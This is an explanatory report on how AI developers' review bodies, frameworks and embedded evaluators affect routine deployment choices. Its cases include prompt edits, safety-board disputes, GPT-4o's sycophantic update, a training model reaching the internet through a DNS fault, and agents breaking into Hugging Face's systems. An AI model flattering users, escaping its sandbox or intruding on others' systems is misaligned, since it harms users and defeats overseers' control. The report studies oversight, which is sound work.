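# Review bodies for AI deployment decisions and their effect on routine choices

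## Routine AI deployment decisions and the idea of anticipated review

A review body for AI deployment decisions is a group, inside or outside an AI company, with authority to examine other people's deployment decisions. Model releases are the obvious decisions for it to examine, but a model in use also depends on many smaller choices about its instructions, filters, tools and network access, and a small body can review only a few of these. It might still improve the rest if the people making them know that any choice could be reviewed. Tax authorities and courts that supervise officials rely on a similar effect. Most of the evidence comes from settings like these, because no published study appears to measure the effect inside an AI developer.

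### One line in a system prompt

In April 2026 Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, was about to release Opus 4.7, a new model that tended to be wordy. Its engineers had spent a few weeks adjusting Claude Code, the company's programming tool, to suit the model. As one remedy for the wordiness, they added an instruction to the system prompt, the standing text that a model receives before anything the user types. The instruction limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100, unless the task needed more.

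According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which InfoQ (2026) covered the following month, the team tested the prompt for several weeks, saw no decline on the evaluations it had chosen, and shipped the line with the model on 16 April. Anthropic was already investigating complaints about Claude Code's quality, which turned out to have two other causes as well. As part of that investigation, engineers deleted lines from the prompt to see what each one did, using a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both the new model and its predecessor, and Anthropic removed the line on 20 April.

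A bad test score would presumably have kept the line out of Claude Code's system prompt, and a colleague with doubts might have too. Anthropic mentions no person or committee outside the team that had to approve it. The company has since promised to run a broad set of evaluations on every system prompt change to Claude Code, and has built tools that make such changes easier to review and audit. The harm here was worse code, and Anthropic may well treat a line with obvious safety consequences differently.

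Other companies have had weaker controls. In February, Fortune (2025) quoted a co-founder of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, as saying that an employee had changed the prompt of its chatbot Grok without asking anyone for confirmation. By May xAI had a review process for prompt changes, but the company said someone had got around it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025).

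### Major releases and routine decisions

A major release puts a new model, or one with markedly greater abilities, into use. A routine decision is a deployment or configuration choice that a team makes in the ordinary course of work, below that level. Many routine decisions are configuration changes, which alter how a model runs without replacing it. Examples include:

- adding or deleting a line in a system prompt;
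- changing how much effort a model puts into an answer by default (Anthropic lowered this setting for Claude Code on 4 March 2026 and reversed itself on 7 April);
- discarding a model's earlier reasoning when a user has left a session idle;
- moving the threshold at which a safety filter blocks a request;
- letting a model use a new tool, such as a company's code repository or internal chat;
- setting the network rules that keep a test environment off the internet.

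The last of these can have serious consequences, even though it seems routine. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, the Chinese technology site IT之家's summary of an OpenAI post, describes how a model in training gained limited internet access on 20 September 2026 by using a fault in the configuration of DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

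The boundary between the two classes is blurred. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT‑4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, expecting the change to be fairly subtle. The update involved further training, so it was more than a configuration change but well short of a new model. It made the model flatter users and validate their doubts and anger, and OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) concludes that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch". The number of people affected is part of the reason, since ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI's first repair was itself a configuration change, an edit to the system prompt made late on a Sunday night, before a full rollback that took about 24 hours. Requiring committee review of every prompt edit would have delayed that repair.

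Prior approval means review that a decision must pass before it takes effect. OpenAI applies it to large steps. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review that a model must pass to move from research to internal use and then to public release, and its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. After-the-fact review examines a decision that has already taken effect. It lets most work proceed without delay, but a bad decision stays in effect for a while first, as Anthropic's line did for four days.

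The review rate is the share of decisions in a class that the body examines. For example, a body that examines 20 decisions a year from a class of 2,000 has a review rate of 1%. These figures are hypothetical because no developer appears to publish a count of its routine decisions, so outsiders can't calculate the actual rate.

### Correction, rules and anticipation

A review body can improve decisions by correcting the ones it examines. For example, it can reverse a prompt change so that users get the better prompt. But if it reviews a random 1% of decisions, it will on average fix only 1% of the bad ones, even if it never makes a mistake. Selecting cases carefully can raise that share. Selecting cases because someone has objected (complaint-led selection) can also raise it, but only if the bad decisions are visible enough for people to notice.

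A review body can also issue a rule that others follow. If it decides in a single case that any change affecting how a model answers questions about suicide needs a clinician's opinion, every team can adopt that rule the next day. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) lists this as one possible job of such a board, which could interpret a company's ethical principles, in general or in a particular case, and so influence a wide range of decisions that it never sees. A conscientious team may follow the rule because it had not known what to do, rather than out of fear.

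Anticipated review is the influence of a possible later review on a decision, whether or not that review ever happens. For example, an engineer runs one more evaluation, or writes down why she chose a threshold, because somebody might ask. British civil servants have a handbook for a similar situation, *The Judge over your Shoulder* (2018), which aims to help them anticipate the questions they will face if someone challenges their work in court. The 2006 edition claims to emphasise best practice "rather than what you can get away with", and gives recording reasons as an example.

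The handbook combines published rules with the prospect of review, as most real institutions do. The deterrent effect is the change that this prospect causes in decisions that are not reviewed. If the rules alone were enough to shape those decisions, a company could keep them and drop the spot checks, but if the prospect of review is what influences staff, the checks have to continue and staff have to believe that their decisions may be checked.

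The effect could also be harmful. Schuett and colleagues warn that other teams might assess risks less thoroughly if they rely on the board's work. This seems most likely where teams believe that the board looks at everything, so a body that reviews only a small share of decisions has reason to correct that belief. Review can also fail through displacement, where staff move the conduct to a place or form that nobody reviews. For instance, they might make a contentious change through a filter setting because the body reads only prompts.

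### Four conditions for a deterrent effect

The claim that a small body can improve decisions it never examines needs a form that evidence could contradict. It holds, on the account used here, where four things are true of the staff who make routine decisions:

1. They know that the body exists.
2. They think that it could select one of their decisions.
3. They can predict the standard it would apply.
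4. They expect an adverse finding to cost them something.

The list adapts work on criminal law by the lawyer Paul Robinson and the psychologist John Darley. Penn Today (2004) reports Robinson's view that a legal rule can influence people only if they know it and are in a state of mind to use that knowledge. He also holds that people who actually offend have the rules wrong more often than not. For a rule to influence people, they must also believe that breaking it will harm them more than it benefits them. *The Difficulties of Deterrence as a Distributive Principle* adds that these hurdles together typically prevent deterrence, even where no single one would. The hurdles would compound in the same way for a review body. If each of the four conditions held for 70% of staff, independently of the others, all four would hold for only about 24%.

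Knowledge of the review body is the easiest condition to check, because a company can ask its engineers. Selection for review depends on what the body can see. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that staff from four outside organisations would work as "embedded assessors". Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, as saying that the assessors had very narrow scopes and no access to the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to employees beyond those it has approved in advance, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. For now, an engineer whose work lies outside those scopes has little reason to expect the assessors to examine it.

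A simple standard is easier to predict. Hunter, Bretherton and Halliday (2016), in *Legal Compliance in Street-Level Bureaucracy*, studied how British housing officers applied the legal concept of "vulnerability" in homelessness cases. They argue that a simple provision makes officials more likely to know the law and requires no legal skill of them. An AI deployment rule such as "Do not raise this threshold without running these tests" is easier to anticipate than "act responsibly". But staff may meet the letter of a simple rule and stop thinking.

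Having to reverse a change, explain it in writing or watch colleagues read the criticism may be enough of a consequence to meet the last condition, without any threat of dismissal. How severe the consequence must be is an empirical question.

Deterrence is probably more likely to work on engineers than on offenders. Robinson and Darley worried that people in the heat of the moment cannot use what they know. A team that tests a sentence for several weeks has time to think about who might read it later, although a team repairing a fault at midnight has much less. A deeper doubt is whether the list is right to treat staff as people who respond to expected consequences. Platt, Sunkin and Calvo (2009) write in *Judicial review litigation as an incentive to change* that local officials' reactions to court challenges "cannot be wholly understood in terms of incentives". If routine decisions improved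 where staff expected no bad consequences from an adverse finding, either the fourth condition would be wrong or something other than deterrence would be causing the improvement.

### Why administrative courts are the natural comparison

An administrative court decides whether public authorities have acted lawfully. In England and Wales the High Court does this through judicial review, where anyone with a "sufficient interest" can argue that an authority failed in its legal obligations, acted unfairly or exceeded its powers (Platt, Sunkin and Calvo, 2007, *Does judicial review influence the quality of Local Authority Services?*). The court usually rules on whether a decision was lawful and leaves open whether it was the best one. Under merits review, the reviewer can also substitute a better decision. Courts resemble an AI review body in the small share of decisions they review. Officials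 decide far more cases about housing, benefits and immigration than judges could ever hear, so if courts improve administration broadly, they must do it largely by influencing decisions that never reach them. Researchers have also studied for decades whether courts have this effect.

The comparison is limited because a person refused housing knows about the refusal and can complain, whereas someone using a chatbot rarely knows that a filter threshold has moved. A court's orders also bind the housing authority, while a company's review board may only advise. A housing authority's internal review is closer to a company's in-house review, and Halliday, Cowan and Hunter use records of it in *Adjudicating the implementation of homelessness law* to examine how far, and under what conditions, it affects the first decision. In *What is judicial review for and what should we expect of it?*, Simon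 Halliday, a scholar of public law, also cautions against expecting too much of courts. He thinks compliance is likely to come from outside supervision and internal control together, with help from professional bodies and auditors. Even evidence that judicial review improves decisions would therefore reflect courts working alongside those other controls.

### The measurement problem

When the prospect of review leads an engineer to quietly drop a risky change, there is no incident or finding to count. A review body can count adverse findings, but a low number can mean either that staff comply or that the reviewer is weak.

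Suppose a review body checks 50 configuration changes drawn at random from 1,000 and finds one fault. If 2% of a company's changes are faulty and the reviewer catches every fault in the sample, the expected number of findings is 50 × 0.02 = 1. If 20% of another company's changes are faulty and the reviewer catches one fault in ten, the expected number is also 50 × 0.20 × 0.10 = 1. The two annual reports would look identical, but the 950 unexamined changes would include about 19 faulty ones at the first company and about 190 at the second.

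On 26 March 2026, Anthropic shipped a change that discarded old reasoning from idle sessions. A bug made the software keep discarding reasoning at every later turn, so Claude became forgetful and repetitive. Several human and automated code reviews had missed the bug, as had automated tests. After finding the cause, engineers reran the automated reviewer on the same code with fuller context. Opus 4.7 found the bug, but the older Opus 4.6 did not. Repeating old reviews with a stronger reviewer is therefore one way to estimate how much the original reviewer misses. A single bug proves little, though, and Anthropic does not report how many false alarms the stronger reviewer raised.

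Criminal justice has the same gap between findings and conduct, but researchers have measured it there. *Does Criminal Law Deter?* (Robinson and Darley, 2004) compiles figures for the United States around 2000 that put the number of offences at about 25.5 million. Police knew of 40% of them and made arrests equal to 8.7% of the total, and courts convicted in 1.3%. Convictions therefore greatly understate the level of crime. The estimate of total offences comes from a government survey that asks people about crimes against them, including those they did not report to the police. AI companies have no equivalent survey for routine decisions, and many of the people affected could not answer one.

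A fall in faults would not show that the prospect of review had made employees more careful, either. Robinson and Darley observe that the results of studies claiming a deterrent effect commonly have another persuasive explanation, such as that offenders were in prison and could not offend. Similarly, a company might respond to its first adverse finding by taking away most employees' right to edit prompts, and faults would fall for that reason alone.

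A sounder test would give two groups of comparable teams different chances of review, then have separate assessors grade a sample of the decisions the body did not review. Because this grading is itself a kind of review, teams in both groups may become more careful if they learn of it beforehand, which would shrink the difference between the groups.

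## What AI developers' written rules send to review

A company could run that experiment only if its review body could select routine decisions for review. OpenAI's published rules give its internal body, the Safety Advisory Group, no procedure for doing this. The group examines deployments that could contribute to mass deaths or enormous economic damage, and few prompt edits seem that dangerous to the engineers who make them. Outside evaluators also began work at Anthropic and OpenAI in the autumn of 2026. The team at Anthropic seems better placed to notice routine decisions, although its announced task is to assess risk in general.

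### Which OpenAI rules are in force

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains the company's main rules for reviewing deployments. Version 2, from April 2025, replaced a December 2023 test version that set up the advisory group, according to AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, an entry in an online archive of AI policies. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI said in August 2026 it was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or crossing the thresholds in it.

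OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still used the existing framework to classify the Astra model. Version 2 is therefore the best available guide to who decides what, though working practice has probably changed. By August OpenAI was tightening network access and permissions across its research systems, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

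A second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, explains how the company intends to meet California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI (2026) published it in May and said that the Preparedness Framework remained "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. The *Frontier Governance Framework* refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for more detail on who decides about deployments.

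### From the advisory group to the board

Under the Preparedness Framework, a decision about a powerful model goes through five steps:

1. Staff test the model and send the results to the Safety Advisory Group in a Capabilities Report.
2. The group judges whether the model has crossed a capability threshold, or asks for deeper research. A "High" model significantly increases an existing route to severe harm, and a "Critical" one opens a new kind of route.
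3. If the model has crossed a threshold, staff set out the planned protections in a Safeguards Report. The group can recommend deployment, ask for more testing or recommend stronger protections.
4. OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or a delegate, accepts or rejects the recommendation.
5. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision and demand reports. The board can reverse the decision or order a different course.

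OpenAI's advisory group can't stop a deployment on its own. Leadership appoints its members for one-year terms, chooses its chair, and may decide without it. OpenAI says explicitly that the group has no ability to "filibuster". If leadership nearly always accepts the group's recommendations, teams may still have to treat them much like orders. But OpenAI does not appear to publish how often leadership rejects them, so outsiders can't easily tell how much an adverse recommendation affects a team.

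On one point the group does have the last word. If it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, the group decides.

The board committee is further from daily work. OpenAI (2025) described it, in an account of the company's voluntary commitments, as overseeing major model releases. The committee now belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the company's nonprofit. There is no stated lower limit on the decisions it can review, so it could presumably ask about a single filter setting, but directors seem unlikely to do that unless something has already gone wrong. Some critics doubt that even the largest decisions get enough attention. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that follows OpenAI's restructuring, points out that state attorneys general secured commitments about this kind of safety decision, and it sees early warning signs of weak oversight by the nonprofit.

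The advisory group may not take part in every safety review between research, internal use and public release. OpenAI wrote in November 2026 that its determinations at each stage "may be reviewed with" the group.

OpenAI records the group's decisions and reasoning internally. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation, except where the material is highly sensitive. For major deployments, OpenAI also promises to publish its reasoning, with redactions where necessary. These records could help staff predict the standard the group applies, which is one of the four conditions for a deterrent effect. However, the reasoning covers model capabilities and the safeguards for them, so it would tell an engineer little about how the group would view a change to a chatbot's tone.

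### What counts as a covered deployment

The framework applies to a new or updated deployment with a "plausible chance" of reaching a capability threshold, if no existing Safeguards Report addresses the risks. OpenAI gives four examples:

- every frontier model that it plans to release externally;
- any AI agent that substantially extends what such systems can do, including significant agents used only inside the company;
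- a significant change in a model's deployment conditions that makes the existing reports no longer reasonably applicable;
- an incremental update that brings an unexpectedly large gain in capability.

Most configuration changes could come under review only through the third example. OpenAI's illustrations of it are letting customers fine-tune a model, releasing the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and adding significant new features. These are all much larger changes than editing a line in a prompt.

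OpenAI's framework also covers a narrow range of risks, with thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. It defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI removed persuasion in version 2 because the risk did not fit this definition, and now handles it through other policies. An update that makes a chatbot flatter its users, like the one to GPT‑4o in April 2025, would probably fall outside the framework unless it also made the model much more capable.

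Google DeepMind also aims its rules at severe risks. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) described the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework that way when they introduced it, in an announcement the company updated in April 2026.

A high threshold is sensible for a small committee that reviews everything above it, but somebody has to notice when a small change crosses it. Teams that are unsure can ask the advisory group, but a team that wrongly believes its change falls below the threshold has no reason to. OpenAI makes the group responsible for overseeing adherence to the framework, which could be read as permission to check a sample of the changes that teams judged to be out of scope. However, the framework neither requires such a sample nor includes a method for choosing one.

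### Three routine decisions under OpenAI's rules

If an OpenAI team added a word limit to a system prompt, like the one that made Claude Code worse, the change would almost certainly not reach the advisory group. It would give the model no new ability to help with weapons or cyberattacks, and no Safeguards Report is likely to depend on it.

The answer might change if the line were a safeguard. If a report relied on an instruction to refuse certain laboratory questions, deleting that instruction could make the report inapplicable and bring the deployment back into scope. The engineer would have to know that the report relied on it. OpenAI's examples of covered changes do not include system prompts, so she would get no warning from the list.

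**A looser safety filter.** Suppose a team adjusts a filter so that it blocks fewer requests. OpenAI lists automatic blocking of unsafe requests among its possible safeguards, and for each safeguard it says staff will choose a way to measure effectiveness and a minimum level. Imagine that the minimum is 95% of requests for help with a biological weapon, and that the adjustment takes the filter from 97% to 93%. The Safeguards Report would then be wrong about the system in use, and there would be a strong case for sending the change to the group. If the filter fell only to 96%, there would be a much weaker one. (The percentages are hypothetical.)

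This is probably the clearest of the three cases, because the team can use a number to decide when to ask for review. But this works only for filters that appear in a Safeguards Report, and a harassment filter would normally be outside the framework. OpenAI also promises to re-examine its safeguards if it finds reasonable evidence that they are not working as expected. That promise seems to be aimed at safeguards that fail, and a deliberately loosened filter is still working as its owners expect.

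**Internet access for a test agent.** The April 2025 framework gives less guidance here because it concentrates on deployment. It requires safeguards during development only for models at the Critical level. For a model at the High level in cybersecurity, it requires safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use, so a small test could easily happen before that requirement applies.

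OpenAI has since dealt with much of this problem through a rule. After its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026, OpenAI concluded that it should train frontier models with no live internet access. An engineer can apply this rule without asking what a committee would think. OpenAI also has teams of its strongest models continually try to reach the internet from inside the research systems. This tests the network settings directly, so it may reveal a fault even if no reviewer selects the decision that caused it.

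The rules are less clear about exceptions and related cases. The *Frontier Governance Framework* states that models run with restricted outgoing network traffic "by default", which suggests that someone can lift the restriction, but OpenAI does not say who. OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines call for live monitoring that alerts an on-call employee and can pause a run, and for agent transcripts that nobody can alter afterwards. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, these guidelines cover reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, and exclude internal and external deployment. A team testing an agent in another setting might not know which rule applies.

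One further provision could cover all three decisions. For High models, OpenAI says it will require a formal process to ensure that staff authorise, document, test and approve "all modifications to systems, applications, and infrastructure" before deployment. Taken literally, this would include a prompt edit. More than one person should approve changes to critical infrastructure. However, the provision is in a list of security controls, in an appendix that OpenAI describes as illustrative, and the approver could be a close colleague of the person making the change. The provision doesn't connect these approvals to the advisory group.

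Such a process would still be useful to a review body because it is supposed to leave comprehensive records and a way to undo each change. A body that wanted to review cases at random would need a list like the one these records could provide.

### What OpenAI says the law requires

OpenAI uses a much lower bar in the *Frontier Governance Framework*, its document for regulators. Systemic risks in that document include a material contribution to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The document also covers harmful manipulation and loss of control over a model. Some decisions that fall outside the Preparedness Framework could therefore matter under these laws.

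OpenAI commits to updating its safety report on a model covered by the EU's AI Act if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the risks has been materially undermined. One of its examples is a change in how it uses the model, or connects it to its own systems, that materially increases risk. Of all the triggers in the two documents, this one seems closest to a configuration change, and giving an agent access to the internet or to internal code might well qualify. But OpenAI promises to respond with a risk assessment and then an updated report, so an engineer would not have to wait for permission.

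OpenAI will also decide every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It can skip an update if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if a more capable model is due within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer. The first exception matters for routine decisions because loosening a filter can make a model's capabilities easier to misuse without changing them. The company "may from time to time" run lighter tests between full assessments, for instance when it has reason to believe a model's risk profile has changed.

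Outside scrutiny of safety decisions is mostly optional under OpenAI's written rules. The company says it may seek input from independent evaluators and other experts. Its commitments on information security are firmer and include SOC 2 Type II audits, in which an outside auditor tests whether a company's controls worked over a period of months. These auditors commonly test a sample of records, so the audits may be the closest OpenAI comes to random review of ordinary changes. However, their purpose is to protect data and systems, and OpenAI does not say whether they cover prompts or safety filters.

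Two OpenAI companies are responsible for compliance, one for California and one in Ireland for the EU. OpenAI promises to assess the document at least once a year. If it finds it has not followed the EU code, it will draw up a plan to correct this. The board committee sees material changes to the document, which again are different from the decisions teams make under it.

### Complaints and incidents

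OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets any employee raise a concern about a possible violation of the framework or about how the company is implementing it. OpenAI promises to track and investigate these reports and to take proportionate corrective action where it substantiates them. This is a form of complaint-led selection, and it has an advantage over selection by a distant committee because colleagues can see a team's changes as they happen.

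The route covers only violations, so someone who thinks a filter change was unwise but within the rules has nothing to report. OpenAI also does not say in the framework that the advisory group will hear complaints, so staff cannot assume that the body that knows most about the safeguards will look at them.

A routine decision can also come under review after it causes trouble. OpenAI has a response plan for safety incidents, which it can learn about from automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators or the press. Investigators then look for the root cause, which could be a prompt edit or a network rule. An engineer at OpenAI probably has more reason to expect this kind of review than one by the advisory group. That would encourage her to avoid failures that people will notice and trace back to her, but it gives her much less reason to worry about a change that makes thousands of answers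 slightly more dangerous without producing an incident.

### Embedded evaluators

Anthropic pledged in September 2026 to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access comparable to an employee's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same. Both companies also made commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the accord's signatories pledged to partner with external auditors or evaluators.

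Anthropic's first partner for embedded evaluation was the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business Faculty leads the work. Anthropic writes in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that embedded evaluators can follow the decisions that govern how models are built and deployed, talk directly to employees, and verify that a company is keeping its safety commitments. An evaluator who did all this could examine routine decisions. The details were still unsettled, and Anthropic acknowledged that no standards yet existed for what evaluators should see or how they should report.

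On 15 October, Anthropic gave more substantial access to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits. Anthropic says it cannot veto what METR publishes about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrow redactions, which METR can question in public.

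An engineer at Anthropic could now reasonably think that an outsider might come across her prompt change and write about it. Six people will read only a small part of what the company does, but that may be enough to make engineers believe their own work could be selected. Under the published terms, METR cannot reverse a decision. Its influence depends on whether Anthropic's managers dislike public criticism enough to put pressure on the team responsible.

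OpenAI's embedded assessors come from METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, four organisations that study AI models, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as offering "deep access" to internal models and systems, including source code, training data and monitoring systems. But each organisation has a defined task. The blogger thezvi quotes the terms at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe two of the projects.

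| Evaluator | Subject of the work | Main terms | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Company-wide risk assessments | Six people; publishes without approval, subject to narrow redactions | CNA |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report | Needs approval to publish | CNA |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert their developers' control, and whether anyone would detect it | Six people for four months; can explain publicly what limited its work | Apollo Research |
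| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Sets its own priorities within the agreed run and access | thezvi |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality and coverage of alignment tests made after the main training | Six weeks on site | Transluce |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers, but will also publish findings | thezvi |

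The four projects at OpenAI cover models and the tests and monitors around them. METR might find a network fault if it affected the training run METR is studying, since METR can examine records of what the model did there. It has no comparable reason to examine the records on a ChatGPT filter. thezvi objects that none of the projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which he regards as an evaluator's primary function. This objection seems right for routine decisions, because an evaluator can learn a great deal about a model without learning who changed its settings or whether that person followed the rules.

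Staff also have limited ability to alert the assessors to a bad decision. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo can speak to and can withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical infeasibility. OpenAI says that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Apollo may publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can disclose that and explain how this limits the conclusions. This gives OpenAI some reason to cooperate, but an employee with doubts about a colleague's configuration change might still prefer to talk privately. METR proposed in October that developers allow private staff interviews.

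OpenAI has preliminarily agreed to a broader METR assessment of its monitoring, subject to agreement on the scope. OpenAI and Transluce also plan a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027. Transluce would receive information for it on how test results inform model release decisions.

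## Cases in which AI deployment decisions met or missed a review body

Several years before outside evaluators moved into AI companies, OpenAI and its main investor, Microsoft, set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review AI systems before release. Outsiders probably know more about how people treated this board than about how they treated any other review body in the industry, because several of those people testified under oath in a lawsuit in 2026. The board reviewed models, so its history is only indirectly relevant to prompt edits and filter settings. But the disputes about it concern a limited trial, enhancements to a model and a claimed exemption, all cases in which someone could easily have thought review was unnecessary.

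### The GPT-4 test in India

In 2022 Microsoft tested GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released, on Bing users in India without their knowledge. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* summarises an April 2026 New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. According to this summary, OpenAI had advised against the test, and Microsoft went ahead without clearance from the safety board.

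OpenAI's directors, who sit on a separate board, learned of the test by chance when an employee mentioned it to one of them, Tasha McCauley, after a directors' meeting. Altman had attended the meeting but did not mention the test, according to Windows Central's *Sam Altman's ouster as OpenAI CEO was reportedly a cocktail of deception*, which draws on reporting by The Wall Street Journal.

Altman may not have known about the test, in which case he had nothing to tell the directors. Madhyamam also reports that nobody told OpenAI's leadership about the deployment at the time. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI having advised against the test, unless more junior staff gave that advice.

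Microsoft spokesperson Frank Shaw at first told The New York Times that the tests in India did not involve GPT-4. After The New Yorker published its investigation, the company confirmed that they did.

Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, testified about the episode in 2026. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports her view that the model did not present a huge risk, but that the company needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful".

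Her worry about precedent is also about whether later teams would expect their decisions to be reviewed. The next team with a deadline would have noticed whether skipping the safety board had consequences, and there is no report that it did. The researcher Jacob Hilton described the incident as "kind of completely ignored".

Microsoft's staff presumably knew that the safety board existed. If OpenAI had advised against the test, they also had a fair idea of what the board would say. They seem to have lacked the last of the four conditions for a deterrent effect, an expectation that an adverse finding would have consequences for them. A more innocent explanation is that they thought a trial inside a search engine didn't count as a release. In that case, a clearer definition of "release" might have been enough, without any penalty.

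### What OpenAI's directors heard

In the winter of 2022, Sam Altman told OpenAI's directors that the safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, but Helen Toner, a director, later learned that it had approved only one, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, an article by the education company DeepLearning.AI. The article is about an excerpt from a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, who relied on insiders, so the account is indirect. It is unclear whether Altman was mistaken or deliberately misled the directors, and whether OpenAI released the other two enhancements without approval.

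The directors relied on the chief executive to tell them what the safety board had decided. If the safety board had sent them its decisions directly, they could have corrected the error at once. Executives also have more reason to describe a decision accurately when they know that directors will see the original. Sending decisions directly would add little work, since it requires no additional reviews.

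The directors heard even less about ChatGPT. Shivon Zilis, a director at the time, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about its release without "any semblance of board communication", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022 as a research preview, using a model from a series it had finished training months earlier. The launch might have looked fairly routine from inside the company, but it became one of the most consequential in the industry's history. This is a reason to doubt that teams can always tell which of their decisions are small.

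### Murati's account of a claimed exemption

Mira Murati was OpenAI's chief technology officer until 2024. In a recorded deposition heard in court in May 2026, she said Sam Altman had told her that OpenAI's legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the safety board. She checked with Jason Kwon, the general counsel. Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati testifies under oath* (2026) quotes her as saying that "what Jason was saying and what Sam was saying were not the same thing". Dupré's *Under Threat of Perjury* (2026) reports that she answered "no" when a lawyer asked whether she believed Altman had been telling the truth. Murati testified that she sent the model to the safety board anyway.

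An earlier version of the story, based on a screenshot purportedly of Murati's Slack messages, identified the model as GPT-4 Turbo. In the screenshot, Altman attributed the exemption to the legal team. OpenAI's lead counsel disputed this, according to Windows Central.

If Murati's account is right, this is a rare documented example of an AI executive choosing review when she had an excuse to avoid it. She may have expected someone to ask later why the model had skipped the safety board, which would make this a case of anticipated review. But she may instead have wanted the model reviewed, or have distrusted Altman enough to check anything he told her, and either motive would have led her to do the same thing without expecting questions.

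Murati was also unusually well placed, because she could call the general counsel and expect an answer, and could send a model to the safety board on her own authority. A junior engineer who heard from the chief executive that the lawyers had cleared a change would probably have gone ahead. A review body that wants such cases to reach it could require a written exemption with a lawyer's name on it, which anyone on the team could ask to see.

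Murati gave this evidence in Elon Musk's suit against Altman, OpenAI and Microsoft, which accused them of betraying OpenAI's nonprofit mission. Musk's lawyers used her testimony to attack Altman's credibility, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). Altman testified that Musk had wanted to profit from OpenAI, control it, and pass that control to his children when he died. OpenAI argued that Musk was mainly trying to undermine a competitor to xAI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. These replies concern Musk's motives and do not bear on whether Altman misstated the lawyers' view.

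OpenAI announced in March 2024 that the law firm WilmerHale had investigated the directors' dismissal of Altman in November 2023 and had concluded that concerns about product safety did not cause it. That conclusion does not rule out that Altman gave the directors or Murati wrong information about the safety board.

The jury rejected Musk's suit after deliberating for less than two hours. It found that he had missed the legal deadline for filing, and the judge then dismissed the case (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The verdict therefore does not establish whether Murati's account is true.

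### The GPT-4o update and the testers' doubts

The GPT‑4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 for flattering users seems to have gone through review before launch. According to OpenAI's own account, published that May, staff ran automated evaluations and safety tests, and expert testers spent time talking to the model in what the company informally calls "vibe checks". OpenAI says it also ran A/B tests, which compare the reactions of users given the new version with those of users who keep the old one.

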